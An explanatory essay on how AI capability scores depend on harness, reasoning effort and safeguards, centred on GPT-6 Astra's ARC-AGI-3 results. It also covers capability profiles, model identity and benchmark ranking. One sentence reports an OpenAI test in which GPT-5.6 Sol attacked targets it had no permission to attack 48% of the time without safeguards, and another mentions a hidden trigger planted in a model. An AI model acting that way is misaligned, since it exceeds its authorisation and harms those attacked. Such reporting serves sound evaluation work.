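METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because of its harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation makes the games and runs the official tests. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, called Standard, and 99.9% with another, called Provider Adapter.

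These percentages combine the credit a player earns for each level it clears, so they are not shares of games solved. The credit depends on how the player's number of actions compares with the median for people who completed that level, and later levels count for more. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

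### What each harness keeps

During a long game, the record of play becomes too long for a model to process at once, so the harness must select what to send the model each turn. The Standard harness sends past observations and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. Its instructions invite the model to repeat in its replies any information it may need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary, a step called compaction.

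OpenAI had argued for these features in July. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on four games with four versions of the harness.

| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Average score |
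|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | dropped | yes | discarded | 9.2 |
| Standard with summaries | summarised | yes | discarded | 63.1 |
| Summaries without notes | summarised | no | discarded | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | summarised | no | kept | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The exact shares are unreliable because each average comes from one run per game. On one game, two runs with the Standard harness scored 58.17 and 18.11. Lencevicius also chose games for which published results already showed a large gap.

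A simpler experiment in the same study shows why memory matters. A low-cost OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, saw a fact early in a task and needed it later to choose among ten options. It always chose correctly when it had the whole history, and also when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When the fact was dropped and the model couldn't look it up, it was right 7.5% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. An ARC-AGI-3 player who forgets a rule may be able to rediscover it, but that takes extra actions, which lower the score.

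### Twelve scores for one model

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at the high setting, two steps lower. ARC Prize tested six settings with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
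| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness, though Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter harness, partly because the scores are already near 100%. We can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points, since switching to the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

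Comparisons between models are misleading if they ignore these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and that the news site had done so too. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra still leads, but by 55 points instead of 92.

Safeguards are another test condition that can affect a score. In a test of whether models attack targets they have no permission to attack, OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra never did. The 48% figure therefore applies to Sol without some of the protections in the product customers use.

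So each score measures a combination of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), harness, effort and safeguards. This leaves open whether a single number could measure the weights alone.

### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities are dispositions, as fragility is, and they define a disposition as a "stable, intrinsic feature of a system". A model's mathematical capability is then a matter of what it would do if someone gave it problems of various kinds. They write the chance of a behaviour v as

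p(v | π, θ),

where π stands for the relevant properties of the context and θ for those of the system. To measure a disposition, a tester keeps the system fixed, varies the context and records how the chance changes.

Testers have to decide what belongs to the system they are measuring. Voudouris and colleagues note that "model" can mean the bare weights, the weights with instructions and safety filters, or a whole product with search tools and fact-checkers. Similarly, a glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and box together may be hard to break. The researchers think no choice is correct in every case, and that testers should say which system they measured.

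If we define the system as Astra's weights, the harness is part of the context, and the system's capability is a function that gives an expected score for each combination of game, harness and effort. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are averages of that function under different conditions. If we define the system as the weights together with a harness, the two scores belong to two different systems. Both definitions are consistent, and neither gives the weights a single score.

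The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a related account in 2024, the conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. This helps separate inability from refusal, since a model that declines to answer a question may know the answer. But it doesn't settle Astra's case. With the Standard harness, Astra wrote detailed notes and plans, so it was presumably trying as much as a model can. Whether it would succeed still depended on what the harness kept, much as a person's success on a long puzzle would depend on whether someone kept taking away their notes.

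Other researchers include the test conditions in their definitions of capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability relative to a range of questions, a range of prompts and a minimum score. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need more training. By that definition, Astra's skill at the games was mostly latent under the Standard harness, because switching to the other harness brought it out without any training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions, so a single failure does not show that a capability is missing.

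### Whether dispositions have to be intrinsic

Suppose we load identical copies of Astra's weights on two machines and connect each to a different one of the two harnesses. If the September results are typical, one copy will score about 63% and the other nearly 100%. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, so if these scores measure a property of the weights, that property is extrinsic.

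Jennifer McKitrick's *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, though many philosophers think all are intrinsic. A key loses its power to open a certain door if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Similarly, one of two identical towns may be vulnerable to attack while the other is protected by a wall.

A defender of the usual view can reply that the key still has the power to open locks of a certain shape, but the door no longer has such a lock. Likewise, Astra's weights always have the disposition to score nearly 100% if someone connects them to the Provider Adapter harness. McKitrick answers that a thing can have both an intrinsic disposition of this kind and an extrinsic one.

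Whether capability is extrinsic or intrinsic matters little for measurement. An extrinsic capability depends on the harness the model has, and an intrinsic one is defined in terms of a harness, so we have to name the harness with the score in either case.

The demand for intrinsic properties does rule out some measures. Voudouris and colleagues object to statistical methods that estimate capability from a group of models, because one model's estimate can change when others are added to the group. Values on the Epoch index can change in this way.

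### The best score under any harness

One could still define a model's true capability as its best score under any harness, since a low score in a poor harness may be as misleading as a sprinter's time in heavy boots. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness with lasting memory, programming tools and helper agents, which they say pushes measurement toward a model's "true maximal underlying capability". They report that it raises the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. They used a published result for the 30% because their own runs with the developers' harnesses scored lower, and they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

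A model's best score is useful as a lower bound on its ability. A model that scores 99.9% under fair conditions can play the games, whatever it scores in other setups. A low score may only mean that nobody has found a good harness, which matters in safety testing because underestimating a model can be dangerous.

Defining true capability as the best score has a serious problem, though, because the harness can solve the games instead of the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which is described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness" and scored 95.3% on the public games. In the extreme case, a harness could store a solution to every public game and ignore the model, so every model's best score would be 100%.

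We therefore have to exclude some harnesses, and the limit we choose is a convention, like the choice of reference machine for universal intelligence. Testing on unfamiliar games partly solves this problem. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize left such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who built the harness.

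The choice of permitted harnesses can also change the ranking. Karten and colleagues tested two models on LongCoT-Mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems.

| Model | Prime Agent | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.1% | 68.1% |

Opus 5 leads with Prime Agent, and Sol leads when each model uses its developer's harness. Opus 5 ranks first by best score, but Sol would have ranked first before anyone had tried Prime Agent. The study gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences may not be real. Even so, a model's best score so far can rise when someone writes better software, even if the model's weights stay the same.

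The best score can also rise through luck. If ten harnesses are equally good and their scores vary by chance in a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. A developer who tries more harnesses will therefore tend to report a higher best score even if none of them helps. Epoch AI runs some of the same risk when it keeps a model's highest score on each benchmark.

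The harness matters most for tasks that depend on something harnesses handle differently, such as memory. Karten and colleagues also had three models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and in that task the choice of harness made little difference compared with chance.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness tests how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use those features. The shared interface of the Standard harness is an advantage for comparing models, but it may not handicap them all equally. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so losing it may hurt them more than it would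 hurt models trained without it.

### When two systems count as one

We can't say whether a number identifies a system until we have decided what counts as one system. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the writing on language models assumes an answer without a framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, drawing on an analogy with software and on social epistemology, the study of knowledge in groups. Ordinary software shows why levels are necessary, because counting programs, releases, installed copies or running processes gives a different number each time. Astra is one named model, but it may be running as thousands of copies, and ARC Prize tested it in twelve combinations of harness and effort.

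In *Position*, Glukhov (2026) argues that model identity is a convention. The obvious criteria are behaviour and internal structure, but he thinks neither is enough. Behavioural tests can show that two models differ but can't prove that they are the same. Two models could agree on a million prompts and differ on the next, perhaps because someone has hidden a trigger in one of them.

Comparing models by their internal structure draws too many distinctions. In a simple neural network, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. Ten units have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. A strict comparison of the weights would treat each order as a different model, although all of them would get the same score on every test.

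Glukhov accepts naming and comparing models, but asks people to state their rule for counting two models as the same. A compressed copy might count as the same model to a user who tolerates small changes in behaviour, and as a different one to an engineer who compares weights. Tolerances need care, however, because being within two points on a test is not transitive. Model A can score within two points of model B, and B within two points of model C, while A and C differ by more than two.

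*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives a more specific criterion. Two systems of a given kind are identical if they perform the same technical function, follow the same criteria of trustworthiness and keep compatible levels of trustworthiness. On this view, a bank's system for predicting credit risk remains the same system after retraining changes its weights if it still does that job and meets the same standards to a compatible degree.

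This matches how people talk about products that change over time, but it makes identity depend on where and how people use a system. If one of the standards is remembering what happened earlier in a long task, Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter could be different systems. Ferrario also requires identity to be an equivalence relation, so "compatible" can't simply mean "close".

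Regulators need a rule they can check. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, an indicative criterion for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The rule is meant to assign legal duties, not to define a model's identity. It is a poor guide to capability, since a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot, and Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no further training. The guidelines also generally treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so whether a modified model counts as new can depend on who does the training.

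| Criterion | Astra with the two harnesses | A model that another company has briefly retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | same | different |
| Same behaviour on every input | different | almost certainly different |
| Ferrario's criterion | same if trustworthiness is compatible | same if function and trustworthiness are preserved |
| The Commission's one-third rule | same | same if below the threshold |

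No criterion in the table uses a capability score alone, and two systems with equal scores could fail any of the first three.

### Recognising a model from its answers

A model's answers reveal much more about which model it is than its score does. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time. When wrong, the first always answers 12 and the second always answers 15. Both score 50% on average, however often we ask. But a model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving no wrong answers in ten attempts, so ten answers from each will almost always tell them apart.

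In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin turned this idea into a test that customers can use to check whether an online service is running the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. If answers from different sets are less alike than answers from the same set, by more than chance would explain, the service's output distribution differs from the model's. The three researchers tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from that of Meta's released weights.

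Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained one to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These methods can recognise models but not rank them, because a distinctive answer isn't necessarily a good one. Glukhov's point about behaviour applies to them too. A test may find no difference because it used too few answers or the wrong prompts. The answers also depend on the whole system, not just the model, so a change to the instructions or safety filter could look like a change of model.

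### How finely a score sorts systems

A test with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, from 0 to 500 correct, but chance blurs the differences between them. If each question is an independent success or failure, the standard error of a score near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. For 95% confidence that two models really differ, the gap has to be about 1.96 times that, or 6.2 points.

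The threshold is smaller near the ends of the scale, at about 2.7 points when both models score around 95%. Only about 25 steps fit between 0 and 100% if each is as large as the threshold at that point. Comparing the models question by question can lower the threshold, because the same questions are usually hard for both. If their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the threshold near 50% falls from 6.2 to about 4.4 points. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the threshold.

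This calculation does not apply directly to ARC-AGI-3, which has fewer games and awards partial credit. The 40-point gap between the two Gemini runs on one game suggests that chance can have a large effect there too, although averaging over many games reduces it.

Having scores too close to tell apart is another relation that is not transitive. On the 500-question test, we can't separate a model with 48% from one with 52%, or the one with 52% from one with 56%, but we can separate 48% from 56%. Measured scores therefore don't divide models into natural classes. A tester can draw class boundaries, for example at every multiple of ten, but then models with 49.8% and 50.2% are in different classes while models with 50.2% and 59.8% share one.

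With unlimited questions, we could find each model's exact expected score under fixed conditions. Having the same exact score is an equivalence relation, so the scores would sort models into classes, as temperature sorts bodies, without identifying any one model. Different models could share a class, and one model could belong to several classes as its harness or effort changed. Astra's twelve combinations of harness and effort already have eleven different scores.

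A single number can identify a set of weights in a stronger sense. Engineers routinely compute a file's cryptographic hash, a long number that in practice no other file shares. A hash of Astra's weights would be the same with either harness, and it would change if someone swapped two hidden units, even though the swap would not affect any answer. But like a serial number, the hash contains no usable information about capability.

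A capability score can help identify systems only by ruling out a match. If two services claim to run the same model with the same harness, effort and safeguards, but their scores differ by far more than chance can explain, at least one of the claims is false. Services with equal scores may still be running different models.

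## Capability profiles: many numbers for each system

A model's score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the harness. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K and 13.3% of those in OlymMATH Hard, though the makers of both tests say they measure mathematical reasoning. Neither percentage alone shows how well the model reasons. A capability profile is meant to show this by giving a separate level for each kind of ability.

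*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* estimates such profiles for 15 language models. The method rates how much each test item demands of each ability, then finds the level of demand at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The small DeepSeek model's level for quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands level 2, while a typical OlymMATH Hard problem demands around level 4, and level 5 on some scales, so one set of levels is consistent with both results.

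### Rating what each item demands

The method uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring another ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online. Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete the item. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, points out that volume closely resembles METR's measure of task length. METR's time horizon is therefore roughly one of the 18 numbers in this profile.

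Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 or above and three example items for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of the items and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. As co-authors, they probably knew the rubrics well, so outsiders might agree less with GPT-4o.

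The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but success on it depends largely on finding the relevant details in the text. None of the 20 benchmarks met the researchers' standards for testing what its makers claimed and nothing else. A model's average scores on "reasoning" or "knowledge" benchmarks are therefore a poor substitute for a profile.

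### From success rates to a level

The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of measuring how much Meta's Llama 3.1 405B knows about the natural sciences. The researchers sort the items by how much of this knowledge they demand. At each level, they keep only the items whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that they don't mistake a failure at hard logic for a lack of scientific knowledge. This leaves about 3,800 items. They then plot the share of items the model solves at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which crosses 50% at a demand of 4.3.

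A model with a level of 4.3 has a 50% chance of solving a task whose demand is 4.3. Its chance is higher on tasks with lower demands and lower on tasks with higher ones, so it may still fail some tasks below 4.3.

Llama solved 62% of these items. If the researchers added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, that percentage would drop below 40%. But Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its curve and its level of 4.3. The level depends much less than the percentage on how many hard items the test contains.

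The level also does not depend on which other models took the test, because the calculation uses only Llama's own results and the ratings of the items. Adding a sixteenth model would leave the first 15 profiles unchanged, whereas a new model can change existing values on the Epoch index. The levels still depend on the rubrics and on who applies them. High levels are less certain, because the rubrics stop at "5 or above" and the researchers add an artificial point to each curve that pulls success towards zero at level 20. Some models have levels above 5, which come from extending the curve beyond the rated items.

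A profile distinguishes systems more finely than one score does. If each of 18 scales distinguished only five levels, there would be 5¹⁸, or nearly four trillion, possible profiles. But two copies of a model would still share a profile, and the same weights might get a different profile with another harness.

### Predicting success on new items

The researchers tested the ratings by using them to predict which items each model would solve. Their predictor combines many simple decision trees and works from the 18 demand ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a predictor based on the words in each question and with a Llama model they trained to predict success from the full text.

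The table shows how often each predictor gives a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the prediction for every item.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
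| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on the ratings only matches the trained Llama model, but it took four seconds to train for each model, while the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings are more useful for unfamiliar benchmarks, where the other two predictors lose more accuracy. There, their advantage over the trained Llama model is greater when predicting results for GPT-4o (0.826 to 0.740) than for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models (0.710 to 0.704). The researchers think a shortage of very hard items explains the weaker predictions for strong models.

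These results support the demand scales more directly than the 18 ability levels. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model on the raw ratings, and these predictors can pick up combinations of demands that a list of levels leaves out. They found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set, so predicting results on these items may not require 18 numbers.

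Identifying and ranking AI systems seems to require more than one number. Larger models had higher levels for knowledge, while models trained to reason at length had higher levels for logic and quantities, even when they were small. The DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 69.8% of all items, and Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, solved 68.3%. Given that pattern, the two probably reached nearly equal totals through different strengths. A single score would show them as nearly tied and would be little help to someone who needed a model for chemistry questions.

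### Profiles that rank workers, robots and people

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* applies a similar method to six AI systems, using 19,535 items. Its researchers chose 18 abilities, then dropped two because GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave different answers about which items required them. They merged the other 16 into eight because items that required one ability tended to require certain others.

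The six profiles have broadly similar shapes, so one number could rank most of the systems with little conflict between abilities. But it would leave out a lot, because levels varied more between abilities than between model families. Suppose one system has levels of 50 for language and 30 for planning, and another has 45 and 25. The first is better at both, so a single number can rank them correctly. However, an employer deciding what to automate would care more about the 20-point gap between language and planning in each system than the five-point gap between the systems.

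The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires. The answers were largely similar across six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. This makes a single ranking more defensible, since the abilities would have similar weights for different jobs.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published indicators that rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine domains. Expert panels assign the levels by reviewing the evidence rather than calculating them from test results. The ratings, which describe systems from 2025 or earlier, put the best language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction. The experts could not give language models a single level for problem solving, because the models could take problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but reliably handled only level 1 kinds of problems.

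ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction. AIBO has a body and a basic identity, which ChatGPT lacks, but ChatGPT is better at solving social problems. So two systems can have the same level in one domain for different reasons. The levels are also ordinal, so averaging a system's nine levels into one score would assume that a step up in language is worth the same as a step up in robotics.

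Rankings conflict more strongly when they compare AI systems with people. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can reproduce both rankings if a higher value always means a better expected score.

A version of the Epoch index from August 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Leaving out an adjustment for guessing, its equation is

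expected score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and each positive weight w is how much the benchmark depends on that ability. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, science, long tasks done as an agent, and older question-answering tests. By its estimates, the best models had passed every human group in science, were level with skilled generalists on long tasks, and were still behind experts on puzzles.

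One number might still rank the models among themselves, but it can't put people and models in one order that holds for both puzzles and science. The ability estimates are less certain than those of the ordinary index, because the data fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of ten fits placed the human groups differently. No current frontier model had taken the older question-answering tests that define the fourth ability.

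### What "human level" can mean

When people claim that AI has reached human level, they usually compare a model's score with the average score of whoever took the test. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest version of GPQA, experts in the relevant field score about 70% and recent models score more than 85%. The result would look very different if the comparison group were schoolchildren or the general public.

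*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes to use the whole world population. It defines the level of an item as

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of people in the world who would answer correctly. With a base B of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that only one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. A system's level for each ability then corresponds to a degree of rarity among people.

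The 18 general scales already followed this idea, but their designers used a base of 10 for every scale as a rule of thumb. The later study estimates the base separately for each ability. Suppose the right base were 10 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge. One person in 1,000 would then reach level 3 in reasoning, but one in 64 would reach it in knowledge, so a system with a 3 on both scales would be stronger in reasoning, relative to people. The researchers report that, after calibration, current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. "Human level" is therefore a different point on each scale, and a system can be above it on one and below it on another.

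Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of humanity. The researchers started with published results from tests such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and asked a language model to adjust them for age, schooling, language and other differences. They checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the items mostly stayed in the right order. But this check covers only populations that took the tests, so it is weaker evidence about those that didn't.

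This approach also makes the levels relative to a population again. If better schooling raised the share of people who can solve an item from 1% to 10%, the item would drop from level 2 to level 1. An AI system that could barely solve it would drop too, even though the system hadn't changed. However, the human population changes much more slowly than the population of AI models.

### What an average of ten domains leaves out

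In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned a human-referenced profile back into one number. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It uses a standard theory of human abilities to divide that thinking into ten domains, including mathematics, vision and three kinds of memory. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

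The total hides how uneven GPT-5's profile is. It had full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. Fares Fourati objected that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of another. His alternative, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the power mean, a family of averages:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

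With p = 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, so a system scores well only if it does well under both lenient and strict averaging. GPT-4 scores about 7% and GPT-5 about 24%.

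Both measures put GPT-5 ahead. No power mean could rank GPT-4 higher, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains. But the size of the gap depends on the measure. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the first and more than three times GPT-4's on the second.

When each system scores higher than the other on some ability, the choice of average can decide which one ranks first. For example, system A might score 90 and 40 on two abilities, while system B scores 60 and 65.

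| Average | A (90, 40) | B (60, 65) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 65 | 62.5 | A |
| Geometric | 60 | 62.4 | B |
| Harmonic | 55.4 | 62.4 | B |

The order changes when p is just below 1/2. Fourati's measure gives A about 60 and B about 62, so B ranks first.

The right average depends on whether one ability can make up for another. In the workplace study's examples, someone who forgets tasks they meant to do later can compensate by planning carefully, but good spatial reasoning doesn't help a driver who has never learned to work the controls. The study uses a weighted geometric mean as a compromise, with weights from the employees' answers. If the first ability has 70% of the weight for a job, A scores about 71 and B about 61, so A ranks first again.

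Fourati's objection is strongest for work that requires every ability, and weaker if a system can avoid the tasks it does badly or get help with them, for example from a harness that stores notes. A pure geometric mean would give GPT-5 a score of zero because it lacks one kind of memory, although people found the model useful.

An arithmetic mean of a profile also requires that the abilities share a unit. If the designers doubled every score on the second ability, A would have 90 and 80, and B would have 60 and 130, so B would now lead on the arithmetic mean, by 95 to 85. The geometric mean keeps the same order after such a change, but it requires that a score of zero means none of the ability. If the designers instead added 100 points to every original score, A would lead on the geometric mean, by about 163.1 to 162.5. The level rubrics are designed to provide a shared unit and a true zero,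 but they do not establish either.

### Who chooses the abilities

Which abilities people include in a profile can change the ranking. Splitting the second ability in the example into two closely related ones would give A scores of 90, 40 and 40, and B scores of 60, 65 and 65. B would then overtake A on the arithmetic mean, by 63.3 to 56.7. *A Definition of AGI* gives ten domains equal weight, and three of them concern memory, so memory counts for 30% of the total. Merging those three into one domain, with all domains still weighted equally, would cut this to 12.5%.

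The two sets of demand scales also use different rules for counting abilities. The general scales keep two abilities separate if people can imagine many tasks that need one but not the other. The workplace study merges abilities that its own items tend to demand together, so a different collection of items could have produced six or ten abilities instead of eight.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers test how well the abilities predict results and keep the useful ones. This is a good answer to the objection that the choice is arbitrary. Neither the OECD's levels nor the AGI score has passed such a test. The team adds that approaches such as Hendrycks's lack general scales, so a domain score still depends on how hard the chosen questions are.

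But designers can't always use prediction to decide which abilities to list. Suppose they replace the second ability in the example with the average of the two. A then has 90 and 65, and B has 60 and 62.5. Anyone can calculate the old profiles from the new ones, so both lists allow exactly the same predictions. A now leads on both scales and appears to dominate B, but B would still do better on a task that needs only the original second ability. Even the claim that one system dominates another therefore depends on listing the abilities that tasks really use.

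Each level in a profile is also a single number, so the same questions apply to it as to an overall score. The OECD's language scale combines six things, including the number of languages a system handles and its ability to learn. A level for "knowledge of social sciences" combines history, psychology, literature and art, and a model could be strong in one and weak in another.

Such a mixture should be visible in the data. If a model's success depends heavily on which social science an item is about, its success rate will fall only gradually as the rated demand rises. On the general scales, the curves for social-science knowledge are the flattest of the 18, while those for attention are steep, so the attention level separates success from failure well. Poor ratings could also flatten a curve, so this alone doesn't show that the scale mixes several abilities. Researchers could split the scale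 by subject and check whether the new levels predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the old one. If they do, the old level left out a difference that matters. If no split improves the predictions, one number is enough for that ability, at least on the kinds of tasks they have tested.

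## Ranking the frontier models of 2026 when benchmarks disagree

Even if every number in a capability profile is sound, two models can lead on different benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, about twice the 30.16% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July 2026. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Opus 5 leads 63.6% to 57.2% when both models can use tools.

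Luck is unlikely to explain the gap on the exam. With about 2,500 questions and scores near 60%, a gap of about 2.7 points is enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The models may have had different tools, which could account for part of the gap. Astra's other ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, would only widen its lead on the games.

Indices that combine many benchmarks can also put different models first, as Epoch AI's general and software engineering indices did with Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 has since passed both models on the general index, but that doesn't show which of the two older models is more capable.

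### Benchmarks as voters

An overall ranking has to combine results from separate benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which models are the candidates and tasks are the voters. They distinguish cardinal systems, which combine numerical scores, from ordinal systems, which use only the order of the models on each task.

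The simplest ordinal rule is majority voting, which ranks one model above another if it leads on more benchmarks. Astra and Opus 5 tie on the two benchmarks above. A third benchmark would break the tie, but with three or more models, majority voting can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The same can happen with majorities of Arena voters.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Office work |
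|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 70 |

A beats B on mathematics and office work, B beats C on mathematics and programming, and C beats A on programming and office work, so ranking the models by who wins on more benchmarks leads in a circle. Three benchmarks can order three models in 216 ways without ties, and 12 of these produce a circle, so circles would be fairly rare if the orders were random.

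Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real examples in HELM's results for older models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, they compared three models by accuracy, response time and answer length, counting faster and shorter answers as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
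| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

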